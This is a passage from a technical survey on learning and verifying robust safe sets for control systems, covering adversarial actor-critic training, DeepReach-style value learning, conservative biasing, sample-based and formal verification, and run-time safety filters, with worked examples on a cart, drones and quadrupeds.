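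Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac published an early method of this kind, ISAACS (Iterative Soft Adversarial Actor-Critic for Safety), in 2023. It trains a controller and a disturbance policy together and rewards some randomness in both so that they keep exploring. The survey by Ganai and colleagues lists it with a system of five state variables. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) report in *MAGICS* that naively training two opponents can cause severe oscillation and prevent convergence. To prevent this, they let the adversary learn faster than the controller by a factor τ.

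A small example shows what the second speed achieves. Let the controller have one parameter θ and the adversary one parameter ψ, and let the value be

J = θ² + 2θψ + ψ²/2.

For any θ, the adversary's best reply is ψ = −2θ, which leaves J = −θ², so the controller should choose θ = 0. If both players instead update their parameters by small gradient steps on J, the result depends on their relative speeds. At equal speeds, the parameters spiral away from zero because the θ² term in J pushes θ outward faster than the adversary's response can push it back. When the adversary is four times as fast, they spiral in to zero. The threshold between the two behaviors in this example is τ = 2, where τ is the adversary's speed divided by the controller's.

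Wang and colleagues prove that a finite threshold for τ exists under certain smoothness assumptions. When τ is above this threshold, training converges if it starts close enough to a local equilibrium and the critic learns much more slowly than the two policies. A large enough τ also makes other stationary points unstable, so small random errors drive the parameters away from them.

At a local equilibrium, no small change in the adversary's parameters lowers the value, and no small change in the controller's parameters raises it once the adversary has readjusted. A very different attack may still do more damage. For example, if a robot would topple when pushed from the right, pushing it from the left can still be locally optimal for the adversary, provided that every push in between does less damage. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the critic at the equilibrium is close to V*.

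MAGICS also changes the critic's updates to account for how both policies would respond to a change in the critic. In the versions that Wang and colleagues recommend, each update takes 1.8 to 5.5 times as much computation as a result. They tested the method on a pendulum that a controller must swing up and balance against a disturbance. Controllers and disturbances from three training methods played each other, and the table gives the percentage of games that the controller won.

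| Controller trained with | Against MAGICS disturbance | Against two-speed disturbance | Against equal-speed disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGICS | 78.8 | 67.4 | 74.6 |
| Two speeds, ordinary critic | 36.4 | 40.6 | 38.2 |
| Equal speeds, ordinary critic | 59.6 | 58.0 | 53.0 |

The MAGICS controller did best against all three disturbances. However, training at two speeds without the new critic did worse than training at equal speeds, so the use of two speeds, the theorem's main ingredient, did not help by itself here. With a more advanced learning algorithm, MAGICS led the equal-speed controller by only 0.5 to 5 percentage points. In a hardware test, a four-legged robot trained with MAGICS for pulls of up to 50 newtons withstood a person tugging it from different angles, while the baseline failed under weaker pulls.

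### Training a network on the equation itself

The second family began with Bansal and Tomlin's *DeepReach* (2020). Its network V(x, s) takes the state and the time s left until a deadline, and it should satisfy

0 = min{ h − V, −∂V/∂s + max over u of min over d of ∇V·f }.

The program draws random states and times and differentiates the network to get the slopes of V. It then computes the best control and the worst disturbance for those slopes, and adjusts the network to bring the right-hand side closer to zero. If u and d enter f linearly and each component has its own limits, the best control and worst disturbance are always at those limits, and the signs of the slopes determine which ones. The program needs no controller or adversary network, so it avoids the risk of a poorly trained adversary.

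V must equal h at the deadline, which later versions guarantee by writing V = h + s·N(x, s), where N is the network. As *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes, training starts with short times and gradually extends them, because the value at a longer time depends on the values at shorter ones. According to *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026), the amount of memory and training required depends mainly on how complicated the value function is, not on the number of state variables. But high-dimensional systems with complex dynamics often have complicated value functions, and the boundary-sampling paper reports that DeepReach struggles with these.

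A small average error in the equation does not guarantee accurate values. In *Contract2Reach*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained DeepReach on a drone that moves only vertically. The learned function labeled nearly every state safe, but 81% of those states failed. One possible cause is that functions with the wrong kind of kink can solve the equation everywhere except at the kink, where hardly any random samples fall.

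Most successors therefore use trajectories again. In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025), Feng, Qiu and Bansal simulate many control sequences to approximate the values of a sample of states. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Park and Tu, 2026) describes the three phases of this method. The network first learns the approximate values, then trains on them and the equation together, and finally trains with a heavier penalty for classifying unsafe states as safe.

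MADR, an extension to systems with a disturbance, uses the current network's gradients to choose the disturbance in each simulated run, so a poor network again produces a weak adversary. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) surveys other successors. Some learn from simplified linear games, and others learn the max–min term from simulator samples when no formula for f is available.

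Lee and colleagues avoid training on slopes altogether. For systems without a disturbance, they divide the time before the deadline into slices and solve them backwards, starting at the deadline. In each slice the network must satisfy

V(x, t) = min{ h(x), (1 − β) V(x, t + Δ) + β max over u of V(x + δ f(x, u), t) },

with β = Δ/(Δ + δ). With their Δ of 0.02 seconds and δ of 0.005, β is 0.8. The value of the later slice is already known, so each pass shrinks errors in the current slice by a factor of 0.8.

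Like the discounted safety equation, this is a contraction, but it mixes in the value of a later time slice instead of the present h. Each pass acts like a random move that advances the clock by 0.02 with probability 0.2 or the state by 0.005 with probability 0.8, so both advance by 0.004 on average. The exact solution converges to the undiscounted value as both steps shrink to zero.

In two of their three tests, Lee and colleagues also simulate the learned policy from each sampled state and train on either the value the run achieves or the value from the equation, whichever is smaller. No policy can achieve more than the optimal value, so the run's value is never too high if the later slices are accurate. This argument fails when there is a disturbance, because a run against a weak adversary can score higher than V*.

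### Which way the errors go

For a controller π and an adversary μ, an exact critic gives V^{π,μ}. This is at least V^π, because μ may not produce the worst disturbance. V^π is at most V*, because π may not produce the best control. A weak adversary therefore makes the learned set too large, and a weak controller makes it too small. The following table gives the sizes of the learned sets for the cart, where the true limit on the push is 0.5. The last column gives the share of the learned set from which the learned controller fails against the full push.

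| Learned controller | Learned adversary | Learned set relative to Ω* | Failures under the full push |
|---|---|---|---|
| brakes fully | pushes with 0.5 | 100% | 0% |
| brakes fully | pushes with 0.25 | 117% | 14% |
| brakes at 75% | pushes with 0.5 | 71% | 0% |
| brakes at 75% | pushes with 0.25 | 100% | 29% |

In the last row the two errors cancel, so the learned set is exactly Ω*. Braking with 0.75 against a push of 0.25 slows the cart as much as braking with 1 against a push of 0.5. But the learned controller cannot keep the cart safe when it starts in almost a third of the set. A plot of the learned boundary over the exact one, like the plot for Li and colleagues' cart, would not show this failure.

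In the pendulum tournament, the MAGICS controller won 78.8% of its games against the disturbance it was trained with but only 67.4% against the two-speed disturbance, so the training disturbance was not the strongest adversary it could face.

The critic's own error can be positive or negative. It changes a state's label only if it is larger than |V*| at that state, so wrong labels cluster near the boundary. If the critic overestimates V* by 0.1 near the cart's curved boundary, about 3% of the states it labels safe are unsafe. In high dimensions, a thin layer at the boundary can hold much of the volume. For example, the outermost 1% of the radius of a 40-dimensional ball contains a third of its volume.

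*Solving Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems Using Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients* (Chenevert, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains a critic, a controller and an adversary on a drone that follows a ground vehicle (10 state variables) and on an air taxi (18). The method first learns the largest robust invariant set inside a target region, using the equation that discounts h directly. The exact solution of this equation is never above zero, but according to the paper, the code counts a state as inside the set only if the network's output is above zero. The learned set therefore includes only states whose value the network overestimates, and an exact network would give an empty set. The resulting policies still reached the target and stayed there more often than policies trained only to reach it.

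Two further errors always enlarge the set. One comes from discounting in the discounted safety equation, as shown earlier. The other comes from a deadline, because a state that fails after the deadline counts as safe. For example, the vertical drone of Lee and colleagues accelerates upwards at Ku − 9.8, where K is the strength of its motor and u is at most 1. With K = 9 the motor cannot support the drone's weight, so Ω* contains none of its states. But if the drone starts at rest 1.5 metres above the ground, at full thrust it falls only 0.58 metres in the 1.2 seconds before the deadline, so the starting state counts as safe.

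### Pushing the errors to the safe side

Including an unsafe state in the learned safe set can cause a crash, which is worse than losing some performance by excluding a safe one. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, note that a learned value function's error "carries no preferred sign". Several methods try to bias this error toward one sign.

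For DeepReach, the sign of the error in the equation determines the direction. Let

ρ = −∂V/∂s + max over u of min over d of ∇V·f,

which is the rate of change of V that the controller can guarantee as time runs. If V ≤ h and ρ ≥ 0 everywhere, the controller can keep V from falling until the deadline. The lowest h on the way is then at least the initial V, so V never overestimates safety. If ρ is negative somewhere, V may be too high. DeepReach's loss penalises both signs equally.

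*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) changes this in two ways. It writes V as h minus a positive quantity, so V can never exceed h. Its main loss penalises the network only where ρ is below a small margin ε. Two further terms keep V from falling so low that every state counts as unsafe. The paper proves that the exact solution with this margin is never above the true value and at most εs below it. For the cart, which needs 4 units of time to stop from top speed, a margin of 0.05 would lower V by at most 0.2. The margin also allows for modelling errors that change the guaranteed rate by no more than ε.

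A trained network meets the condition only approximately. If ρ is at least −δ everywhere, subtracting δT from V gives a guaranteed inner approximation for the deadline T. Finding a δ that holds for every state requires verification, which the next section covers. Givens and colleagues compared the method with DeepReach and MADR on four systems with 3 to 13 state variables. It mislabelled the fewest unsafe states and led to the fewest collisions, and its filter intervened only slightly more often. When they adjusted all three methods to miss equally many unsafe states, it had the smallest unsafe sets, so its advantage did not come just from labelling more states unsafe.

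Jang and Xiao train one network for many arrangements of obstacles, but the network can label unsafe states as safe in rare arrangements. They maximise the volume of states labelled safe, subject to the Hamilton–Jacobi inequality, and search for counterexamples during training. The learned safe set then grows towards the true one from the inside.

Conservative Q-learning lowers the values directly. Li, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Infinite Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add λV to the usual squared error, which penalises high values. Their analysis models this as subtracting λ in every pass. (With the loss as written, the subtraction is λ/2.) For their discounted reach-avoid function V they prove

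V − λ/(1 − γ) ≤ V_λ ≤ V − λ,

where V_λ is the exact solution with the penalty. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.01, the values therefore drop by at least 0.01 and at most 1.

The test used three carts with six state variables in total. The first cart had to reach a target without coming too close to the other two, despite a learned disturbance half as strong as its motor.

| Penalty λ | Size of the learned set relative to λ = 0 | Runs from the set that succeeded |
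|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 85.4% |
| 0.01 | 99.7% | 88.4% |
| 0.05 | 82.5% | 91.3% |

If the smallest set lies inside the largest and the policies are about equally good, the stronger penalty removed roughly ten successful states for every seven failing ones. The networks trained for different lengths of time, so the difference may not be due entirely to the penalty.

The penalty does not work for the invariant set in this formulation. The exact value is also never above zero here, so subtracting any positive amount makes every state's value negative and the learned set empty. Li, Lee and colleagues set λ to zero when they tested this case. The controller stayed within the limits for 600 steps from 79.2% of 1,000 starting states sampled in the learned set, so at least a fifth of those states were unsafe under the learned policy.

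Subtracting a constant from the discounted safety equation does not solve the problem either. On the doomed chain, it lowers the values of a distant doomed state and a state that is safe forever by nearly the same amount, so the two remain hard to tell apart.

Conservative Q-learning originated in offline learning, in which the learner has only a fixed set of recorded data. Learning from recordings helps when trying out controls would be dangerous and no good simulator exists. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) learn a safety value function from recordings of a real car driven at the limit of its tyres' grip. Their constraint function combines the distance to obstacles with the car's stability. In simulations and on a real car, the resulting policy reached its goal more often than the baselines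 and kept larger safety margins.

Offline data create errors in both the maximum and the minimum in the equation. The maximum is over all controls, and the network may overrate those that were never tried in a given state. The minimum is over all disturbances, but the data contain only those that occurred. If the worst gust or the slipperiest patch of road is missing, the effect is the same as that of a weak adversary. Penalising untried controls reduces the first error but not the second.

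### How accurate the learned sets are

Lee and colleagues give the most detailed recent comparison. The first percentage in each cell of the table is the share of truly safe states (those the learned controller actually keeps safe) that the network labels safe. The second is the share of the network's "safe" labels that are false. The first percentage can be derived from the paper's overlap and false-safe figures. None of the three systems has a disturbance.

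| Method | Vertical drone, 3 variables | Quadrotor, 13 variables | Network, 40 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach | 98–100 / 81 | 96.3 / 3.7 | 99.2 / 6.6 |
| DeepReach with simulated values | 98.8 / 1.4 | 99.9 / 0.14 | 98.5 / 0.25 |
| Park and Tu's method | 97.8 / 2.6 | 95.2 / 0.20 | 99.3 / 2.5 |
| Contract2Reach | 99.7 / 0.06 | 99.5 / 0.24 | 99.3 / 3.0 |

These scores are measured against what the method's own controller achieves before a deadline of 1 or 1.2 seconds, not against Ω*. A controller that protects only 71% of Ω*, such as the cart's 75% braking controller, would get a perfect score if its value function described that smaller set correctly. In the 40-variable system, one component influences the other 39. The task there is to reach a target, so "safe" means the controller reaches it in time.

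The learned value functions do worse when their boundaries are compared with an exact one. Lee and colleagues had an exact boundary from a grid for the drone and from a partly analytic solution for the 40-variable system, but none for the quadrotor. They compared boundaries on 100 two-dimensional slices through the state space. On the 40-variable system, DeepReach with simulated values had the fewest false labels, but its boundary had the wrong number of curves on 72% of the slices and was missing on 9%. Contract2Reach's boundary had the wrong number of curves on 27% and was never missing. Such slices take up a negligible part of a 40-dimensional volume, so even large errors on them hardly affect the percentages in the table.

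The results also depend on training settings. On the 40-variable system, the overlap between DeepReach's predicted and actual sets averaged 52% across learning rates, with a standard deviation of 48 points. The overlap averaged 98% for DeepReach with simulated values, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and 92% for Contract2Reach, with a standard deviation of 3 points.

Exact references are rarer for systems with a disturbance. Givens and colleagues had a grid solution with 81 points per axis for their smallest system, which has three state variables and models two aircraft, with the steering of one as the disturbance. Oh and colleagues had an exact set for the pendulum, but for the 36-variable quadruped they could only count falls, which does not measure how much of Ω* the network found. For systems without an exact reference, Feng and colleagues report how often states labeled safe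 fail in simulation, how much of the state space the network labels safe, and the share of the space for which a statistical test bounds the failure rate at 1%.

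## Checking a learned set

A learned value function can have the correct sign at more than 99.99% of states and still let a controller violate the limits in every run. Invariance requires every state in the set to have a control that keeps the system inside the set, so trajectories can leave through one small region that the network wrongly labels safe.

Suppose a network reproduces the cart's Ω* for pushes of up to 0.5, except that at speeds between 1.15 and 1.17 it puts the boundary at x + v² = 2.03 instead of 2. The extra states make up 0.006% of the learned set. The cart again starts at rest at position 0, and the task policy applies full force to the right, with no outside push. The cart reaches the true boundary at a speed of about 1.155, where the learned boundary is wrong, so the switching filter lets it accelerate until x + v² is about 2.02. If the full push starts then, the cart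 stops 0.02 past the end of the track despite full braking. The task policy takes the same route every time, so every run passes through the extra states.

This is partly to be expected, because wrong labels cluster near the boundary and a filter that intervenes as late as possible keeps the system there.

### Random samples

The cheapest check is to simulate the learned policy from many random states and shrink the set until the failures stop. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, do this with a single threshold. Let δ be the highest learned value of any state from which the learned policy fails before the deadline. By this definition, every state with a value above δ is safe under that policy. Finding δ exactly is a hard optimisation problem, so they estimate it:

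1. Start with a threshold of minus infinity, which accepts every state.
2. Draw N random states whose learned value is above the threshold, and simulate the learned policy from each.
3. If any run fails, raise the threshold to the highest learned value among the failed starts, and go back to step 2 with new samples.
4. If no run fails, stop and keep the states above the threshold.

In their tests this took three or four rounds.

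If a share ε of the remaining states fail, then N independent samples all succeed with probability (1 − ε)^N. A clean round therefore shows that the failure rate is at most ε, with confidence 1 − β, as soon as

(1 − ε)^N ≤ β.

For a failure rate of 0.1% and a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶, this requires 13,809 samples without a failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Samples for 95% confidence | For 1 − 10⁻⁶ | For 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ |
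|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1,375 | 3,666 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 13,809 | 36,823 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 138,149 | 368,396 |

Raising the confidence takes few extra samples, but a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. The formula does not include the number of state variables, which is the method's great advantage. Lin and Bansal used a looser formula in 2022, N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1), and so drew 75,683 samples per round for ε = 0.1% and β = 10⁻¹⁶. Each extra round is another chance to pass by luck, so the risk of a wrong certificate is up to β times the number of rounds. This risk is negligible at β = 10⁻¹⁶ but would matter at β = 5%.

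By the same formula, a short test gives only a loose bound on the failure rate. The quadruped of Oh and colleagues survived all 50 of its runs with the rate-condition filter. Since 0.942⁵⁰ is about 0.05, we can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is at most about 5.8%.

The fraction of the set that the procedure discards depends on the network. In Lin and Bansal's tests, it discarded nothing for a car with three state variables that had to avoid a disc, 10% when the same car had to reach the disc, and 26% for three cars that had to avoid each other (nine variables). Of a million fresh samples from the three-car set, 5 failed, a rate far below the certified 0.1%.

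Part of the reduction in the certified set's size comes from using one threshold for every state. In one test, Lin and Bansal deliberately stopped training after 8,000 of the usual 100,000 epochs. The worst errors were near a single heading of the car, but the threshold needed to account for them shrank the set at all headings. Lin and Bansal then trained a second network to predict how badly each state would fail, sorted the states into ten groups by predicted failure, and computed a threshold for each group. This made the certified set 35% larger.

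One can also tolerate a few failures. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, replace (1 − ε)^N by the probability of seeing at most k failures among N samples:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. For the three cars, raising the permitted failure rate from 0.001% to 0.026% increased the certified volume from 0.56 to 0.81. They derive the bound from scenario optimisation, which replaces a constraint on all states by constraints on sampled ones. They then show that conformal prediction, a standard way to turn scores on test samples into a bound for new ones, leads to the same inequality. The choice between the two is a matter of vocabulary.

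Only the network's ranking of states matters here, because changing the threshold can correct a uniform error but not a bad ranking. For a rocket that had to land while avoiding no-go zones, Lin and Bansal at first found no set with a failure rate of 0.01% or less. After they retrained the network on the simulated outcomes of its own policy, giving little weight to errors on the cautious side, they certified a set with a volume of 0.19.

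The bound applies to states drawn from the same distribution as the samples. In the cart example, 13,809 uniform samples have a 46% chance of missing the false region. If they do, a certificate of 0.1% would be correct, since the region is much smaller than that, but the task policy would still drive through it in every run. Sampling states from the task policy's runs would expose the problem, but the new bound would hold only until that policy changed.

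The bound also applies only to the disturbance used in the simulation. Neither of Lin and Bansal's papers includes a disturbance, and both leave worst-case disturbances to future work. Simulating a learned adversary gives a bound for that adversary only. The cart controller that brakes at 75% and was trained against a push of 0.25 would pass any number of simulations against that push, but the full push defeats it from 29% of its learned set.

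### Proofs over whole regions

Formal verification does not depend on samples. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) start from a trained network B and a system without disturbance. To show that B is a control barrier function, they must prove that B is negative at every forbidden state and that the rate condition holds at every state with B(x) ≥ 0.

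One approach gives the negation of these statements to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical and arithmetic formulas. If the solver proves that no such values exist, B has no counterexample. Another approach translates the network into a mixed-integer program. Vertovec and colleagues report that both approaches scale poorly with network size. Branch-and-bound methods instead compute bounds over a region and split the region if the bounds are inconclusive. Before the paper by Vertovec and colleagues, these methods handled only barrier networks built from ReLU units, whose output is piecewise linear and whose gradient is therefore easy to compute.

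Linear bound propagation works for many kinds of network unit. For each small cell of the state space, a verification program encloses every unit's curve between two straight lines and carries these lines through the layers. This gives two linear functions of the state x, one below the learned function B everywhere in the cell and one above it. The rate condition also needs the gradient of B, which is a product of one matrix per layer, so the program must bound products of uncertain quantities.

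The cart's ellipse, B = 1 − x²/4 − v², shows why it matters how products are bounded. With full braking against the worst push and v ≥ 0, B changes at the rate v − xv/2. Take the cell with 1.9 ≤ x ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ v ≤ 0.1. Bounding the two terms separately gives v ≥ 0 and xv/2 ≤ 0.1, so the rate is at least −0.1, which is too weak to prove the condition. Splitting the cell can't complete the proof, because the piece touching (2, 0) still gets a negative lower bound, however small the piece is. But (2 − x)v is never negative in the cell, so xv/2 ≤ v and the rate is at least zero. Such inequalities, called McCormick relaxations, prove the condition for the whole cell at once. Vertovec and colleagues apply them to the layer matrices and to the product of the gradient with the dynamics.

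A completed proof certifies the whole learned set, though that set may be much smaller than Ω*. If the proof fails, either B violates the condition somewhere or the bounds are too loose. Splitting the undecided cells tightens the bounds, and the learner can add any real counterexample to its training data and try again.

Training a network needs no grid, but the proof has to cover every state with cells, so the number of cells can again grow exponentially with the number of variables. With six variables, ten intervals per axis make a million boxes, and the standard way to cut each box into simplices, the cell shape that Vertovec and colleagues use, gives 720 pieces. With the quadruped's 36 variables, halving each axis once makes 69 billion boxes. Vertovec and colleagues refine only where the bounds are inconclusive and process many cells in parallel on a graphics processor. Their method verified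 larger networks than SMT-based methods could, but it helps more with network size than with the number of variables.

A bounded disturbance that enters f linearly would add a term to the rate condition, and a program could bound that term in the same way. Cell-by-cell bounds could also provide the constant δ that turns a value function from ConDR, the one-sided version of DeepReach, into a guaranteed inner approximation.

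### Playing the game before each action

A controller can check at runtime whether it could still stay safe after its next action, so it doesn't need to verify the whole set. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) trains a fallback policy and an adversary against each other in simulation. The training keeps a leaderboard of the most effective policies on each side so that neither side adapts only to the other's latest version.

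At run time, the filter simulates taking the proposed action and then running the fallback policy against the adversary for a fixed number of steps. If the fallback policy wins, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the filter overrides it with the fallback. Because the filter computes the outcome for this pair of policies instead of relying on the critic's estimate, a critic error in a small region, like the one in the cart example, no longer does any harm at this point.

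The two policies can still be wrong. As in training, a poor fallback policy shrinks the accepted set and a weak adversary enlarges it. The method of Nguyen and colleagues can exclude any action that loses the imagined game, but an action that wins against one adversary may still lose to another disturbance. The real disturbance can also move the robot to a state that did not occur in the imagined game, and the fallback policy may lose from there. The result extends beyond the last simulated step if the imagined game ends in a set already proved safe, but not if it merely ends without a violation.

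This check requires a simulation before every action. The cart can need 800 steps to stop against the worst push, so if time is measured in seconds, playing out the full game at every step means computing 160,000 simulated steps per second. This is easy for a cart but demanding for a detailed model of a walking robot.

### Sets defined by a backup policy

Without disturbances, each policy has only one future to simulate, so the run-time check becomes a proof. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) build on this in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*. They start from a small base set that a simple controller provably never leaves. To construct it, they linearise the system around an equilibrium, compute a standard linear feedback law, and take an ellipsoid small enough that the law respects all limits inside it. A learned backup policy steers the system into the base set from outside it.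 The certified set C_T contains all states from which the backup policy reaches the base set within time T without violating a constraint.

C_T is controlled invariant by construction. From any state in it, the controller can follow the backup policy. The next state is on the same trajectory and needs less time to reach the base set, so it is also in C_T. Once the trajectory reaches the base set, the base controller keeps it there. This argument holds for any backup policy, so nobody has to verify the network. A badly trained policy makes C_T smaller, but the set is still controlled invariant.

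The horizon T also limits C_T. Without a disturbance, the cart can stay at rest anywhere on the track, so the states at rest can serve as the base set, with full braking as the backup policy. C_T is all of Ω* when T = 2, but covers only 57.5% of it when T = 1, because the cart can only stop in that time from speeds up to 1.

Yun and colleagues train the backup policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward is 1 when the system first reaches the base set, and the episode ends there or at a violation. With a discount factor β (here not a probability), a starting state has value β^N if the policy reaches the base set safely from it in N steps, and 0 if the policy fails. The best policy therefore reaches the base set safely wherever possible, and as early as possible, which brings more states within the horizon.

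The filter does not switch abruptly to the backup policy. It describes C_T by the function

h_C(x) = min{ lowest h along the backup trajectory, h_B at its end },

where h_B is non-negative exactly in the base set. The program simulates the backup trajectory and computes how each point on it would shift if the current state changed slightly. This yields one linear inequality in u for each constraint at each checked point, plus one for the end. The inequalities keep the margins from shrinking too fast, as a control barrier function does. The backup policy's own control always satisfies them, so a solution exists at every state in C_T. The filter picks the solution closest to the task policy's proposal.

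In a second phase, the task policy trains with this filter as its last layer, and the learning signal passes through the filter. The safety proof doesn't depend on this phase. On a quadrotor, adding the filter to an ordinary tracking policy without training them together was just as safe, but training them together reduced tracking errors by 41% to 45%. The filter has to stay on after training because the trained policy crossed the height limit in every test episode without it.

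The first test used a unicycle model of a vehicle, with lateral position, speed and heading as its state variables. The vehicle had to follow a path that swung 2.5 metres to each side while staying within 1.8 metres of the centre line. With a horizon of one second, the learned backup policy could recover from 33% of the states in the test region, compared with 23% for a hand-designed policy. Some of the remaining states are unrecoverable under any policy. The average lateral tracking error fell from 0.97 to 0.53 metres.

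Yun and colleagues also measured how close C_T comes to the maximal set. They trained a new backup policy with a three-second horizon and computed a reference by Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. On a grid of 256 by 241 points in lateral position and heading, at a speed of 5 m/s, C_T contained 98.18% of the safe points in the reference. This is a very good result, but it covers only one slice of the set, and a favourable one, because the base set is centred on exactly 5 m/s and the backup policy hardly has to correct the speed there. At 12 m/s, the vehicle would first need about 1.4 seconds of full braking. The 98.18% also does not apply to the filter in the driving test, which had a horizon of only one second.

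The second test used a quadrotor with ten state variables, which had to follow a vertical loop without crossing a ceiling half a metre below the top of the loop. Computing a reference set on a grid is impractical in ten dimensions. Among sampled states relevant to this manoeuvre, the learned backup policy recovered from 84% and the hand-designed one from 60%. Near the ceiling, the figures were 69% and 36%. All 10,000 test episodes were safe in both tasks.

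| | Unicycle, 3 variables | Quadrotor, 10 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Training the backup policy | 14 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Training the task policy with the filter | 4.35 hours | 12.75 hours |
| One filtered decision | 0.34 ms | 0.62 ms |
| Time between decisions | 50 ms | 20 ms |

The times are for a single graphics processor. Having the quadrotor avoid two walls as well as the ceiling increased the number of inequalities from 110 to 312 and the time per decision to 0.82 milliseconds. The computation for the shifts grows with the cube of the number of state variables, which is much slower than exponential growth.

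The guarantee does not cover disturbances. Yun and colleagues assume known, deterministic dynamics and leave uncertain dynamics to future work. For the cart without disturbances, the full-braking backup set covers 83% of the constraint set, but Ω* for pushes of up to 0.5 covers only 67%, so a fifth of the states that the method would certify are unsafe once such pushes can occur. The proof also assumes that the inequalities hold along the whole backup trajectory, whereas the program checks a finite number of points. Extending the check to the whole trajectory requires regularity assumptions on the dynamics and a sufficiently fast controller.

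### Covering every disturbance at run time

With a disturbance, the single backup trajectory becomes many possible trajectories, and a sound check has to cover them all. *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) does this for systems of the form x' = f(x, u) + g(x, u)d, with linear limits on state, control and disturbance. It splits the maximal robust invariant set into a target set and a reach–avoid set. The target set is a small region from which a known controller respects the limits forever under any allowed disturbance. The reach–avoid set contains the other states, from which a controller can reach the target set without a violation under the worst disturbance. Like growing a set from the inside, this method leaves out any safe state from which the controller cannot reach the target.

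Training produces a reach–avoid policy, an adversary and a value network. At run time, the filter relies mainly on the policy. At each step, it plans one trajectory without disturbance, taking the first control from the task policy and the rest from the reach–avoid policy. It then solves a second-order cone program, a type of convex optimisation problem, to look for linear corrections to the plan and compute the worst outcome over all admissible disturbances. If the corrected plan stays within the limits and reaches the target set under every such disturbance, the filter applies the task policy's control and stores the plan with its corrections. Otherwise, it discards the new plan and follows the last stored one. When that plan runs out, the system is in the target set and the known controller takes over.

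If the first check succeeds, the filter therefore always has a valid plan. Unlike the gameplay filter, it does not depend on a strong learned adversary, because the optimisation covers the entire disturbance bound. As with the backup set, a poor policy network only shrinks the accepted set.

The learned plan has to leave room for the corrections, though. If the cart's plan brakes with full force, a linear correction can't add braking to counter an unexpected push. If the plan brakes with half the force, the corrections can use the other half to cancel pushes of up to 0.5, and the cart stops after a distance of about v², the same as under full braking against the worst push. So here the half-force plan loses almost none of Ω*, while the full-force plan can fail the check at safe states.

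Robust model predictive control performs a similar check but also optimises the planned trajectory, which makes the problem non-convex and much slower to solve. Taking the trajectory from a network avoids this. The remaining problem still grows quickly because each correction may depend on every earlier deviation. With a 20-step plan, the matrices that describe the corrections and their effects have 1,260 entries for the cart, 29,400 for a system the size of the quadrotor, and about 363,000 for one with the quadruped's 36 state variables and 12 controls. The filter must recompute these matrices at every control step.

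## Maximising reward inside the set

The fallback policy π* keeps the system safe from every state where that is possible, but it may accomplish nothing useful. A cart at rest in the middle of the track stays there, because any movement reduces its margin. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot arm that should catch objects as quickly as possible within its torque limits. They point out that the controller needs the safest action only at the boundary of the safe set. Everywhere else in Ω*, it can choose actions that earn reward.

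### A limit on each action

The task is to maximise the discounted sum of rewards subject to h(x_t) ≥ 0 at every future step, whatever the disturbance does. From a state in Ω*, this endless list of requirements is equivalent to a single rule about the present: choose u from the safe controls U*(x). As shown earlier, a policy that obeys this rule never leaves Ω*. Li and colleagues point out in the dual-robustness paper that what remains is a game on Ω* with fewer controls and no separate constraint. If the disturbance also tries to reduce the reward, the Bellman equation is

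Q_r(x, u, d) = r(x, u, d) + γ max over u' in U*(x') of min over d' of Q_r(x', u', d').

A larger safe set lets the controller get more reward. Suppose the cart starts at rest at position −2 and must come to rest at 2 as fast as possible, and no push occurs. If the controller only has to be safe without disturbances, the trip takes 4 units of time. If it must be ready for pushes of up to 0.5, it has to start braking earlier, and the trip takes about 4.9. If it must stay inside the ellipse from the section on barrier functions, the trip takes at least 6.3, because the ellipse permits only low speeds.

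Choosing controls at random never improves a safety value, but it can improve the guaranteed reward when the adversary can't see the control before choosing. Suppose the reward is 1 when the control u and the adversary's choice d differ, and 0 when they match. Any fixed u gives 0 in the worst case, while a coin flip between two controls gives ½ on average. Li and colleagues therefore let the task policy be random and use a linear program to find the best probabilities at each state. The program assigns zero probability to every control outside the safe set.

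### What to aim for outside the set

The rule has no solution outside Ω*, since no control there is safe against every disturbance. Yu and colleagues consider it meaningless to maximise reward there and instead minimise the worst future violation. Li and colleagues do the same by having the task policy copy the safety policy.

Minimising the worst violation need not bring the system back to safety, as in the example of the cart beyond the end of its track. In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) instead minimise the discounted sum of violations. Suppose a robot is in a state with h = −1 and can return to safety only by passing through ten steps with h = −3. Minimising the worst violation would keep it where it is forever, because returning raises the worst violation from 1 to 3. The discounted sum is 1/(1 − γ) if the robot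 stays and 3(1 − γ¹⁰)/(1 − γ) if it returns, so returning is better under this objective once γ exceeds about 0.96. Ganai and colleagues prove the general result for deterministic systems. If some policy can get back into the safe set, the best policy under their objective also does so, provided γ is close enough to 1.

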